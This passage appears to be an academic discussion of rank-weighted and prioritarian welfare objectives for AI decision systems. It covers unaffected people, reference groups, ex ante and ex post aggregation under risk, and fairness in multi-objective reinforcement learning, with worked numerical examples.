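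This reply and Williams's restriction both make too much depend on whether anyone else is affected at all. In the example of Ann's two job offers, Bob is at 200. If her choice makes no difference to him, both repairs favour the start-up, by 220 to 200. But if her taking the start-up job would also give Bob one extra point for certain, he has to be counted. The rank-weighted score of the start-up is then 185.5, against 200 for the steady job, and the logarithmic objective also favours the steady job. The benefit to Bob reverses the decision, although both people expect to do better with the start-up. Applying either objective to expected utilities would avoid this result, since Ann's 220 and Bob's 201 both exceed 200, but that approach has its own problems when several people face uncertain outcomes.

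Leaving people out also doesn't distinguish between two cases that Nebel compares. In one, Ann will exist whatever happens. A safe option gives her 49, and a risky one gives her an even chance of 0 or 100. The risky option has the higher expected utility, at 50, and she could accept that as a justification even if she ended up at 0. In the other case, the event that determines the risky option's outcome also determines who is born. Ann will exist if the risky option would yield 0, and Bob will if it would yield 100. Choosing the risky option now seems to sacrifice Ann's interests for Bob's, and Nebel thinks the safe option is better if the risky one's expected advantage is small enough.

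Only one person exists in each outcome, so that person has a rank weight of one. The rank-weighted score is therefore 49 for the safe option and 50 for the risky one in both cases, so rank weighting favours the risky option even when Ann bears the risk for Bob's benefit. A square-root transform gives 7 for the safe option and 5 for the risky one in both cases, so it favours the safe option even when both possible futures are Ann's.

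## Should people who are unaffected change the decision?

Leaving Bob out of Ann's choice of job removed a distortion, but it raises the question of when a system may ignore people a decision doesn't affect. A system with an absolute objective can always ignore them, but under rank weights their utility can determine the choice. In Buchak's example, a narrow policy leaves Ann at 125 and Bob at 200, and a wide policy leaves Ann at 100 and Bob at 300. Cecil has the same utility under both. Buchak puts him at 150 and then at 0, and the table adds a case where he is better off than both Ann and Bob. The weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

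| Cecil's utility | Narrow policy | Wide policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.9 | 66.7 | Wide |
| 150 | 141.7 | 138.9 | Narrow |
| 400 | 180.6 | 200 | Wide |

Choosing the narrow policy over the wide one gives Ann 25 points and takes 100 from Bob, so it is justified only if Ann's weight is more than four times Bob's. The ratio of their weights is 5 to 1 when Cecil ranks between them, 3 to 1 when he ranks below them both, and 5 to 3 when he ranks above them both. The narrow policy therefore wins only when Cecil has between 112.5 and 212.5 points.

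Putting Cecil at 0 has the same effect as removing him, because Ann's and Bob's weights are in the ratio 3 to 1 either way. The Gini weights are odd numbers counted up from the best-off person, so someone added at the bottom gets the next odd number and the ratios between the other weights stay the same. Unaffected people who are worse off than everyone the decision affects, whichever option the system picks, therefore never change a choice made with these weights, though unaffected people in the middle or at the top can.

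### The case for ignoring them

In Parfit's "Divided World", the two halves of the population don't know of each other. Parfit compared a state where one half is at 100 and the other at 200 with a state where everyone is at 140. Since the halves have no contact, the inequality can't cause envy or put some people in the power of others. Anyone who still objects to it must think that inequality is bad in itself, or have some other reason to favour the worse-off half. The case doesn't distinguish rank-weighted from absolute prioritarian objectives, because both can favour the equal state. Weights of 3/4 on the worse-off half and 1/4 on the better-off half favour it by 140 to 125, and a steep enough transform of welfare, such as −1/u, favours it too.

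Buchak's version poses a bigger problem for rank weights. Ann and Bob have never heard of Cecil, and he has never heard of them, yet his welfare level determines which policy is better for the three of them.

The result looks stranger when the unaffected person lived long ago. Parfit objected that average utilitarianism makes the case for having a child depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. His example supposes that they lived very well, but research in Egyptology surely can't settle whether to have a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the objection to rank weights. In its example, a policy raises Able from 50 to 54 and lowers Baker from 100 to 90, and the weights are 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off. If Rick, who lived long ago, was at 70, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392. If he was at 10, it lowers the score from 230 to 228. A discovery about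 Rick's life could therefore reverse a decision about two people born thousands of years after him. Evidence that he was even poorer than 10 would not affect the decision, because he already ranks last.

Matthew Adler bases his argument for separability on the strength of people's claims. Suppose Jia is better off under one outcome than another, which gives her a claim to the better one. The strength of her claim may depend on the size of her gain and the level she starts from. It is hard to see why it should also depend on the level of a third person who gains and loses nothing, except through any effect already counted in Jia's own utility.

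Separability also has a practical advantage. According to the encyclopedia, it lets a decision-maker ignore anyone who is sure to be unaffected, such as the dead or people on distant planets. Without it, a system needs at least a rough idea of how well off those people are before it can rank options for its own users. This is also true of choices with uncertain outcomes.

Larry Temkin replies with a case in which other people's levels do seem to matter. Space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet. In two versions of the story, the planet's inhabitants are at the same level and would gain the same amount from the minerals, but in the first they are much better off than people on other planets, and in the second they are much worse off. Temkin thinks the travellers should accept a larger personal sacrifice in the second version. A prioritarian can answer that in the first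 version we merely regret that the asteroid can't go to a poorer planet instead. That regret explains why the first version is disappointing, but it doesn't affect how much the travellers should give up, which is what Temkin's claim is about. People who share his judgement have a reason to reject separability. The judgement is less secure than the one about Egyptology, because it is easy to mistakenly imagine that the travellers could help the other planets.

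### Better for whom?

Buchak's answer to the divided world also rests on her view that an outcome is always better or worse for a particular group. Which policy is better for Ann and Bob doesn't depend on Cecil. Cecil can affect which is better for all three, and she sees nothing wrong with that because he belongs to that group. With the weights of 3/4 and 1/4 that Nebel (2020) uses in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, the wide policy is better for Ann and Bob, by 150 to 143.75.

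This removes the contradiction but leaves an odd combination of verdicts. When Cecil is at 150, the wide policy is better for Ann and Bob as a group and exactly as good for Cecil, yet it is worse for the three together. Buchak compares this to ordinary conflicts between what is good for a family and what is good for a country, but in most such conflicts somebody outside the family loses. She grants that Cecil does not lose here, and attributes the difference to people's positions in the larger group. An administrator who chose the narrow policy could tell Bob that Ann gains 25 points, but would find it much harder to explain why Ann's 25 points outweigh Bob's 100 only because Cecil exists.

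Buchak concludes that distributive ethics has to ask whose good we should bring about, but leaves the answer for further discussion. An operator has to answer it, because the software can't sort people's utilities together until someone decides whose to include.

### When one system runs as several

Suppose one deployment of a system serves Ann and Bob, and another serves Cecil, who is at 150. If the first deployment ranks only its own users, it picks the wide policy. If the operator ranks all three people together, the narrow policy is better. So each deployment can maximise its own score and still leave the operator's overall score lower than it could be.

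Dividing a system by region causes the most trouble where people are poor. Suppose two users in the north are at 20 and 60, and two in the south are at 100 and 200. A policy that changes the northern users to 30 and 40 raises the northern score from 30 to 32.5, but it lowers the score for all four people, with weights of 7, 5, 3 and 1 over 16, from 58.8 to 56.9. The person at 60 is the better off of the two in the north but the second worst off of all four, so in the overall score their loss of 20 points has a weight of 5, against 7 for the other person's gain of 10.

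With I(p) = p², a person's weight in a large population is proportional to the fraction of people above them. Suppose one person is ahead of 10% of their region and another is ahead of 90%. In a ranking of the region alone, the poorer person counts nine times as much as the richer one. In a ranking of the whole population, the ratio is still nine if the region is the richest fifth. If the region is the poorest fifth, 98% of the population are above the poorer person and 82% are above the richer one, so the ratio falls to about 1.2. A global objective is therefore close to utilitarian among the poorest people, even where a local objective would strongly favour the poorest of them.

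Adding up the regional scores is worse. In that sum, the person at 100 has a weight of 3/4 because they are the worst off in the south, and the person at 60 has a weight of 1/4 because they are the best off in the north. Headquarters would then value a point for the richer person three times as highly as a point for the poorer one.

When a company sells the same system to several business customers, contracts often determine the boundaries between groups. Moving Cecil's account onto the deployment that serves Ann and Bob would switch the choice from wide to narrow, although nobody's options have changed. An operator who favours Bob could then easily reverse this by registering one inactive account with a recorded utility of 400. The weights would become 7, 5, 3 and 1 over 16, and the wide policy would again score higher, by 171.9 to 164.1.

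Time periods raise a different problem, because the same people appear in more than one. The earlier scheduler, which can serve only one of two users each hour, does best by alternating if it scores the whole day. If it scores each hour separately, every schedule gets 1/4 in every hour, so it has no reason to alternate. It should first add up each person's utility over the longest period it can measure, then rank people by their totals. Users who left before the period began create a small version of the Egyptology problem. If they did well, keeping them in the ranking makes current users' weights more equal.

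### Why absolute objectives can be split

An absolute objective for the three people is

P = [v(Ann) + v(Bob)] + v(Cecil)

The deployment that serves Ann and Bob controls only the bracket, so whatever maximises the bracket also maximises P. With a square-root transform, the bracket is 25.3 for the narrow policy and 27.3 for the wide one. Under either policy, Cecil adds 12.2 to P if he is at 150 and nothing if he is at 0. A steeper transform might favour the narrow policy, but it would do so whatever Cecil's level.

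If the deployments share a budget, each needs to report only how much another unit of money would raise its own total. Headquarters can then move money to wherever that figure is highest, without seeing any user's utility.

For the split to work, every deployment must use the same transform and utility scale, and headquarters must add totals rather than averages. Adding averages would make each user of a ten-person deployment count a hundred times as much as each user of a thousand-person one. If one deployment's policy changes the lives of another's users, for instance by taking hospital appointments they would have had, the first deployment's score must include those users. Splitting by time doesn't work when the same people reappear, because transforming each month's utility and adding the results gives a different answer from transforming the year's total.

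The two limits of the rank-weighted family also avoid the conflict. With equal weights, the objective is a plain sum, which splits across deployments. Under maximin, if each deployment makes its own worst-off user as well off as it can, the worst-off person overall is also as well off as possible. The conflict arises only for the rules in between, which are the reason a designer would choose rank weights.

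### What a global ranking needs to know

A deployment doesn't need everybody's records to respect the global ranking. To choose between the two policies, the deployment serving Ann and Bob only needs data on whether Cecil's utility is between 112.5 and 212.5. In a large population, it needs the fraction of people above each level of utility, at least over the range in which its own users might move. A central office could estimate these fractions from a sample and publish them as a table.

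Suppose everyone else is spread evenly between 0 and 400, and I(p) is still p². Ann's 25 points are then worth about 36 weighted points and Bob's 100 are worth 75, so the wide policy is better. If everyone else is spread evenly between 0 and 250 instead, the narrow policy is better, because Ann's points are worth 27.5 and Bob's are worth only 10, as half of his lie above everyone else's welfare level.

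Two people can't noticeably change the distribution, so each deployment can treat the table as fixed and add up weighted points for its own users. It is then using an absolute objective, with a transform whose slope at each level is twice the fraction of people above that level. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show more generally that various egalitarian theories converge with prioritarianism when a large enough background population is unaffected by the choice. The size required can depend on the options. The approximation is poor when deployments together serve much of the population, because their combined choices change the table that each relies on.

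The table also requires a single scale of well-being for everyone. If Cecil's deployment underestimates his level by 40 points, he appears at 110 and the choice changes from narrow to wide, even though the figures for Ann and Bob are correct. Separate reward models, each with its own arbitrary zero, can't supply such a scale. If an operator's deployments can't compare levels with one another, the operator can't compute a global ranking, however much data the deployments exchange. An exponential transform is easier to use in that situation because the policy a deployment picks for its own users doesn't depend on where its zero is, provided that those users share a zero and all the deployments share a unit. Different zeros still change how much headquarters values each deployment's gains.

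### Choosing the reference group

Parfit thought that people who hold inequality to be bad in itself would most naturally apply this view to everyone who ever lives, including Inca peasants and Stone Age hunter-gatherers. Limiting it to groups in contact with each other would be coherent but suspicious, since those are the cases where inequality has bad effects. Arneson (2014) objects that such views face a dilemma, because a limit in space or time looks arbitrary, but it is hard to believe that inequality between very distant people is bad in itself. Rank weights face a similar dilemma even for someone who denies that inequality is bad in itself, because any boundary changes the weights, and without a boundary the ancient Egyptians must be included in the ranking.

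Current users are the easiest group to measure. Counting only them is reasonable for a service that affects no one else, and if everyone else is worse off than the users, Gini weights would rank the options the same way with the outsiders included. But many systems affect people who never signed up. A hospital scheduler that ranks only registered patients gives no weight to someone who couldn't register, who may be the worst off of all.

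Counting everyone affected deals with that omission and gives the intuitive answer in the divided world. Buchak notes that it amounts to the competing claims view. On that view, only people with something at stake have claims, and a person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they are than those whose interests conflict with theirs. But the group of affected people changes with the options. Suppose Cecil starts at 150 and we add a third policy, identical to the narrow one except that it leaves him one point worse off. Only Ann and Bob have a stake in the choice between the wide and narrow policies, and the wide policy wins by 150 to 143.75. Only Cecil has a stake in the choice between the narrow and third policies, and the narrow policy wins. All three have a stake in the choice between the third and wide policies, and the third policy wins by 141.3 to 138.9.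 Each policy loses to one of the others, so a system that compares options in pairs could keep switching between them without settling on one.

The system can avoid this circularity by counting everyone any available option would affect. But then including the costlier version among the options brings Cecil into the group and switches the choice from wide to narrow, even though nobody would choose that version over the narrow one. A safer approach is to list everyone a whole class of decisions might affect, such as all residents in a hospital's catchment area, and keep that list fixed from one decision to the next.

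Ranking people within a country makes sense for a public body that answers to that country's residents. National statistics may show roughly how well-being is distributed among them, at least as measured by income or health, and the group doesn't change with each decision. This choice also fits Temkin's point about the American poor. It works badly when a company's decisions in one country affect people in another, because the score then leaves out foreigners. Ranking each country separately would include them, but adding up the national scores would repeat the mistake of the two regions, because the poorest people in a rich country would count for more than people in a poor country who have less but rank higher within their own country.

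Taking all people as the group avoids having to draw borders, but it requires a scale of well-being that covers everyone. Whether "all people" includes the dead and the unborn still matters. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. If they are right, a rank-weighted objective with this scope would in practice rank most options as an absolute one would. Its transform would come from the distribution of well-being across the whole group, so the weight on someone whose life had stayed the same could rise if other people became better off.

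## How should the objective treat uncertain outcomes?

A system rarely knows exactly how its policy will affect the people in the reference group. It can apply a welfare objective ex post, by scoring each possible outcome and then averaging the scores, or ex ante, by averaging each person's utility across outcomes and then scoring those averages. The order makes no difference for a plain sum, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, but it can change which policy the system chooses when the objective favours the worse off.

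Each order conflicts with one of two principles that are hard to deny, though a utilitarian can accept both. Under ex ante Pareto, the system should choose one option over another if it gives everyone better prospects. Under statewise dominance, the system should choose one option over another if it gives a better outcome however the uncertainty resolves.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Besides the veil of ignorance, Harsanyi also used his aggregation theorem of 1955 to argue for utilitarianism. As Nebel presents it, the theorem assumes that people rank prospects by expected utility, and that society ranks prospects by the expected value of their outcomes, whatever values it assigns to them. The theorem also assumes that society prefers one prospect to another whenever everyone does. Harsanyi concluded that society's ranking must be utilitarian.

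If society values a gamble at its expected score and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, the score must be a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose a coin flip gives Carlie 80 and Dave 20 on heads, and Carlie 20 and Dave 80 on tails. Both expect 50, so society must be indifferent between the flip and giving both 50 for certain. The score of (50, 50) must therefore equal the average of the scores of the two outcomes. The same reasoning applies to any two outcomes, so the score must be linear in utilities, and if it treats everyone alike, the weights are equal. Neither prioritarian objective is linear, because a concave transform makes the score curve everywhere and rank weights put a kink in it wherever two people have equal utility.

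Most opponents of utilitarianism keep expected utility for individuals and reject one of the other assumptions. The economist Peter Diamond, an early member of the ex ante school, rejected expected utility for society. The ex post school, which includes Matthew Adler, denies that society must always promote people's expected interests.

### A coin flip against certainty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Carlie and Dave to show that the ex ante school still faces the conflict if someone doubts expected utility theory and requires society to satisfy only statewise dominance, which is much weaker. This version of the example keeps the coin flip but replaces the alternative with slightly less than 50 each for certain, say 48.

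Suppose an AI system can either give Carlie and Dave a welfare level of 48 each or flip a fair coin that gives one of them 80 and the other 20. With a square-root transform, an outcome of 80 and 20 is exactly as good as 45 each, so the sure 48 is better whichever way the coin lands, and statewise dominance requires it. But Carlie and Dave both expect 50 from the flip, so ex ante Pareto requires the flip. Every concave transform produces the same conflict for some sure level just below 50. If expected utility determines how good a prospect is for each person, no absolute prioritarian rule can satisfy both principles.

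Rank-weighted objectives face the same conflict. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, each outcome of the flip scores 35, so the conflict arises for any sure level between 35 and 50. The encyclopedia notes that every ranking that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle faces this trade-off.

A compromise rule replaces each outcome with the welfare level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. It agrees with expected utility when everyone is always equally well off, so it avoids the objection about a lone person. But it still ranks 48 above the flip, and it lets the welfare of unaffected people change the ranking. Suppose the transform is a square root and Ann is alone. The rule then ranks an even chance of 0 or 100 above a sure 49, by 50 to 49. If Bob also exists and has 100 whatever happens, the rule ranks the sure 49 higher, by 72.25 to 62.5.

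A rank-weighted score is already an equal level of this kind because the weights sum to one, so the ex post rank-weighted rule has the same strengths and weaknesses as the compromise. The table gives the encyclopedia's assessments of the absolute rules and adds assessments of the rank-weighted rules, assuming expected utility for individuals.

| Rule | Statewise dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Can ignore unaffected people |
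|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post absolute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ex ante absolute | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average of equally good levels | Yes | No | No |
| Ex post rank-weighted | Yes | No | No |
| Ex ante rank-weighted | No | Yes | No |

### Weighting risks by rank as well

Buchak's theory seems to offer a better answer, because she thinks individuals can rationally give extra weight to their worse possibilities. In one of Nebel's examples, Ann and Bob can either get 3 each for certain or flip a coin to decide who gets 8 and who gets 0. The flip has an expected value of 4 for each of them, but each of its outcomes has a rank-weighted score of only 2. If Ann and Bob put a weight of 3/4 on their worse possibility and 1/4 on their better one, the flip is also worth 2 to each of them. They then both prefer the sure 3, which the objective also ranks higher.

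Nebel shows that this agreement does not hold in other cases. Two people, Cat and Dan, face two equally likely states of the world, and everyone uses the weights 3/4 and 1/4 for risk. In the table, the ex post rule weights the scores of the two states by rank, and the ex ante rule weights the prospect's values to the two people by rank. The last column is for a rule based on the veil of ignorance.

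| Prospect | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Score in each state | Value to Cat, to Dan | Ex post | Ex ante | Veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39, 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| G | 52, 24 | 52, 24 | 31, 31 | 52, 24 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

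The ex post rule ranks C above D, by 32 to 31.5, although D is better for both people almost regardless of their attitudes to risk. Cat has an even chance of 32 or 60 under D, against 32 or 56 under C. Dan has an even chance of 28 or 32 under D, against 24 or 32 under C. The rule ranks D lower because society's score could be either 29 or 39 under D, while C guarantees 32, even though neither Cat nor Dan bears this risk to the score.

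Averaging the scores of the two states without extra caution would favour D, by 34 to 32. But this fix fails when people do well or badly together. Suppose a coin flip gives Cat and Dan either 8 each or 0 each. The average score is 4, so the rule ranks the flip above a certain 3 each, even though Cat and Dan each value the flip at only 2 and would prefer the certain 3.

The ex ante rule ranks E above D, by 32 to 31.5, even though D gives the better outcome in both states. In the first state, D scores 29 and E scores 26, because the lower utility is 28 under D and 24 under E, while the higher one is 32 under both. In the second, D scores 39 and E scores 38, because Cat has 60 under D and 56 under E, while Dan has 32 under both. If we judge Cat's and Dan's prospects by plain expected utility, the ex ante rule scores both options at 34, so it still doesn't rank D higher.

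Nebel adds that someone could find out which state obtains by looking at a napkin. After looking, anyone who ranks outcomes by rank-weighted score will choose D, whatever the napkin shows. The ex ante rule therefore ranks not looking above looking, even though looking itself harms no one, and would still do so if looking gave both people a benefit of less than half a point. This is a serious defect in a system that gathers information before it acts. For example, a scheduler that followed this rule could decline to open a patient record because every possible entry would lead it to make the same better choice.

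Buchak's own argument supports neither the ex ante rule nor the ex post rule. Behind the veil, the chooser doesn't know which state obtains or which person they are. Dealing with the uncertainty about the state first and the person second gives the ex ante rule, and the reverse order gives the ex post rule. Nebel sees no reason for either order and argues that the chooser would treat being Cat in state 1, Dan in state 1, Cat in state 2 and Dan in state 2 as four equally likely possibilities. With weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, this one-stage rule ranks D above both C and E.

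But the one-stage rule can violate both principles. It ranks F above C, although C is better in both states, and F above E, although E is better for both people. It also can't distinguish F from G, because they contain the same four numbers, even though Cat and Dan each have a chance of the good position under F, while Dan gets 24 whatever happens under G.

Nebel claims only that this undermines Buchak's argument for rank weighting, not that it refutes rank weighting itself. Buchak wants to justify a policy to each person by saying that they would have chosen it without knowing who they were, which is hard to do if everyone would reject the policy. She also can't easily abandon statewise dominance, because her theory of individual choice entails it.

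### Equal prospects, unequal outcomes

The numbers in these cases depend on the weights chosen, but the conflict comes from the failure of separability. Nebel illustrates this with four people and Gini weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

| First two people | Other two people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 32, 32 | 32, 32 | 32 |
| 16, 64 | 32, 32 | 27 |
| 32, 32 | 80, 80 | 44 |
| 16, 64 | 80, 80 | 47 |

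Equality between the first two people is better when the others are at 32 and worse when they are at 80. Now consider two coin flips. The first leads to (32, 32, 32, 32) on heads and (16, 64, 80, 80) on tails. The second leads to (16, 64, 32, 32) on heads and (32, 32, 80, 80) on tails. The first flip gives a better outcome on heads, by 32 to 27, and on tails, by 47 to 44. But under both flips, the first person has an even chance of 16 or 32, the second has an even chance of 32 or 64, and each of the other two has an even chance of 32 or 80, so no one has any reason to prefer either flip, however they feel about risk.

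If everyone's utility rises by one point in both outcomes of the second flip, all four people prefer it to the first, but its scores are 28 and 45, still below the first flip's 32 and 47. Ex ante Pareto therefore requires choosing the second flip, while statewise dominance requires choosing the first. Every rank-weighted objective that isn't utilitarian violates separability somewhere, and each violation provides four outcomes that produce this conflict.

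Nebel proves a related result about Buchak's theory of individual choice, and this result is a problem even for objectives without rank weights. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, either Carlie or Dave must take an even gamble between 16 and 64 while the other gets 32. On tails, Carlie gets 32 and Dave gets 80. If both weight chances by r(p) = p², Carlie prefers the sure 32 on heads to the gamble, by 32 to 27, as in the table. Dave prefers the gamble, by 47 to 44, so both want Dave to take it.

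Any objective that treats people alike and separates their interests, including a plain sum, ranks the options equally no matter who takes the gamble on heads. It would therefore favor switching the gamble to Carlie in return for one extra point each, although Dave would need 3 points and Carlie 5 to agree. A system that tries to respect rank-weighted attitudes to risk can thus violate ex ante Pareto even if it is utilitarian about outcomes.

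### A way out for the transform

Absolute prioritarians can avoid the conflict by replying, as they could for Ann's coin flip, that expected transformed well-being determines what is best for each person. Under a square-root transform, Carlie and Dave's original flip between 80 and 20 is worth about 6.71 to each, and a sure 48 is worth 6.93. Both therefore prefer the sure option, which the ex post rule with the same transform also ranks higher.

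This agreement holds in every case. The ex post rule maximises the expected sum of everyone's transformed utilities, which equals the sum of each person's expected transformed utility:

E[v(u₁) + … + v(uₙ)] = E[v(u₁)] + … + E[v(uₙ)]

Each term on the right now measures how good the prospect is for one person. If a prospect is better for everyone, every term is larger, so the rule satisfies ex ante Pareto. It also satisfies statewise dominance, because it still averages the scores of the possible outcomes. According to the encyclopedia, ordinary utilitarianism then becomes the view that violates ex ante Pareto. It would choose the flip because the total is 100 rather than 96, although Carlie and Dave both prefer the sure 48.

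Rank-weighted objectives can't avoid the problem this way. In the four-person example, both flips give each person the same chances of the same levels, so changing how we value a person's chances can't make anyone prefer the flip with the better outcomes.

This way out has a drawback because it changes what counts as good for a person. An equal chance of gaining or losing 30 points now makes Carlie's prospects worse, even though the gain would benefit her exactly as much as the loss would harm her. A defender has to explain why, if the scale already measures the size of benefits correctly.

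Matching the objective's transform to people's own caution also removes the designer's freedom to choose how much priority to give the worse off. Suppose people value their prospects by the square root, but the designer wants to give the worse off more priority and uses v(u) = −1/u. Carlie and Dave each value the flip as much as a sure 45, while the objective ranks either outcome of the flip only as high as both of them having 32. If the alternative is a sure level between 32 and 45 for each, both prefer the flip but the objective ranks it lower. The conflict also returns if people differ in their caution, as they surely do, because one transform can't match them all.

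McCarthy describes an old objection to Harsanyi by the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, who argued that his theorem adds up utilities derived from gambles, whereas traditional utilitarianism adds up well-being measured without reference to risk, and that he hadn't shown the two to be the same. Absolute prioritarians can avoid Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusion by holding that the two differ. They then satisfy all of his assumptions and disagree with him only about which scale measures well-being.

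### The two rules in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a user's return is the total reward they collect in an episode, which is one run of a task. If W is the welfare objective and G is the list of users' returns, the ex ante rule maximises W(E[G]), the welfare of expected returns, which researchers call "scalarised expected returns". The ex post rule maximises E[W(G)], the expected welfare, which they call "expected scalarised returns". When W is concave, expected welfare never exceeds the welfare of expected returns.

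Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, defend expected welfare because they want to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. In their example, one policy picks one of two users at random in each episode and gives that user a return of 1 and the other 0. Another policy gives both users slightly less than 0.5 every time. They measure welfare by the geometric mean of the returns, so the first policy has a welfare of 0 in every episode, and expected welfare is higher under the second. The ex ante rule takes the geometric mean of the expected returns, which are both 0.5 under the first policy, so it scores that policy at 0.5 and ranks it higher.

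Rank weights of 3/4 and 1/4 give the same choices. The table sets the sure return at 0.4.

| Policy | Returns in an episode | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sure return | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue the opposite. They say that a system must optimise the welfare of expected returns (the ex ante rule), because the welfare function is non-linear and so expected welfare can't guarantee fairness. The non-linearity explains why the two rules differ, but it gives no reason to prefer either one. In the lottery, the ex ante rule gives both users the same expected return but leaves one or the other with nothing in every episode. They could have made a better argument from ex ante Pareto, since both users have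 a higher expected return with the lottery.

Their method also doesn't optimise the objective they argue for. At each step, it rewards the system for the increase in the rank-weighted score of the returns so far. These increases add up to the final score over an episode, so the method maximises expected welfare. Siddique and colleagues call this equivalent to maximising the welfare of expected returns, but with rank weights the two are equal only if the users can be ordered from worst off to best off in the same way in every episode. No single ordering fits every outcome of the lottery, where expected welfare is 0.25 and the welfare of expected returns is 0.5.

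An example from the same paper counts against its argument. Two users have returns of 10 and 2, and the system can give one more point to either. It should help the second user, or the first if the returns are reversed. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. Always helping the worse-off user leads to (10, 3) or (3, 10), while always helping the better-off user leads to (11, 2) or (2, 11). Both policies give each user an expected return of 6.5, so the ex ante rule ranks them equally. Expected welfare is higher when the system helps the worse-off user (4.75 versus 4.25).

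Siddique and colleagues switch to the ex ante rule for evaluation, averaging returns over many runs before they compute welfare. One of their tasks is to conserve two endangered species. A policy that let one species die out in some runs and the other in the rest could look balanced on that measure, even though a real ecosystem under that policy would lose one of them.

### How often does the same person take part?

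*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends the ex ante rule when a user's utility comes from many executions of a policy and the ex post rule when it comes from a single execution.

 

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives a patient's treatment plan as an example of the second kind, because patients care about their own result, not the average over all patients. The distinction therefore depends on how often the same person takes part. A hospital may run its policy thousands of times, but most patients go through a given treatment only once.

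If the same two users take part in the lottery repeatedly, their luck tends to even out. Suppose the system adds up each user's returns over all episodes before applying the rank weights. Over 100 independent episodes, the lottery's expected welfare is about 48 per episode, against 40 for the sure return. The lottery is already ahead after four episodes. So an ex post rule can accept lotteries that repeat often enough, provided it scores totals over the whole period. This doesn't help if a single coin flip at the start decides which user the system favours from then on.

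Scoring too short a period causes the opposite problem. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a system that applies the objective to the rewards at every time step and adds up the results. That suits dangers that matter when they occur, but not the earlier scheduler, whose users have to take turns.

Expected welfare (the ex post objective) is harder to optimise than the welfare of expected returns (the ex ante objective). Fan and colleagues prove that, for the geometric mean, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best ex post policy in every problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. In small problems, an efficient algorithm can find the best ex ante policy. Optimising the ex post objective also requires the system to remember what each user has received. In one example, a randomly chosen user receives one point, and the system must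 then give a point to everyone except one user. A system that remembers can leave out the user who already has a point, so everyone ends with one. With ten users, a system that leaves someone out at random achieves this only one time in ten. Otherwise, one user ends with two points and another with none. Each user's expected return is still one, so both systems get the maximum score under the ex ante objective.

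*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) combines the two rules. It transforms the returns within each episode, takes expectations, and then applies a concave function to the results. A designer could use the inner transform for each person's own caution and the outer function for priority between people, so the two could differ in strength. The combination still can't satisfy both principles. With square roots inside and rank weights of 3/4 and 1/4 outside, Carlie and Dave's flip scores 6.71, more than the 6.63 for a sure 44 each. But if we apply the same weights to the square roots in each outcome, the flip scores only 5.59 whichever way the coin lands.

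## How strong should the priority be, and how does it change with the size of the population?

After choosing a family of objectives, the designer still has to decide how much priority to give the worse off. For a power transform, the exponent γ sets this priority. An extra point of utility for someone with half as much utility as another person counts 2^γ times as much, which is about 1.4 times for the square root (γ = 0.5), 2 times for the logarithm (γ = 1) and 4 times for −1/u (γ = 2). For rank weights, the designer can conveniently set the priority with the exponent k in I(p) = p^k. The plain average has k = 1, the Gini weights have k = 2, and larger values approach maximin. In a large population, a person's weight relative to the average is k × p^(k−1), where p is the fraction of people above that person.

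| k | Weight of the worst-off person | Weight of the median person | Share of the worst-off tenth | Worse-off half against better-off half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 15% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 19% | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 27% | 7 to 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 41% | 31 to 1 |

Surveys can help set k or γ, but k also requires the relative sizes of the groups respondents had in mind, and γ requires the groups' utility levels. Nord found that people gave the worst off about five times the weight of the best off. If they had three equal-sized groups in mind, the bottom third's weight is 3^k − 2^k times the top third's, which gives k = 2. With two equal-sized groups, the ratio is 2^k − 1, and k is about 2.6. For a power transform, a factor of five means γ is about 2.3 if the best off have twice as much utility as the worst off, and about 1.2 if they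 have four times as much.

### Is a ratio of 1,999 to 1 a defect?

Under Gini weights, the worst-off of n people counts 2n − 1 times as much as the best-off, which is 3 to 1 for two people and 1,999 to 1 for a thousand. The ratio grows almost entirely because the best-off person's weight shrinks. As the population grows from two to a thousand, the best-off person's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.001 times the average, while the worst-off person's rises only from 1.5 to 1.999 times. The median person's weight stays close to the average. The worst-off user of a large service therefore counts only about twice as much as the median user, whether the service has a thousand users or a billion.

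So the ratio shows how little a gain at the very top is worth, rather than excessive concern for the worst off. Suppose all thousand users have 100 points, and a change would take one point from one user and give G points to another. The loser drops to the bottom of the ranking and the gainer rises to the top, so the score rises only if G exceeds 1,999. That is hard to defend, because the loser still has 99 points and is only one point behind everyone except the gainer.

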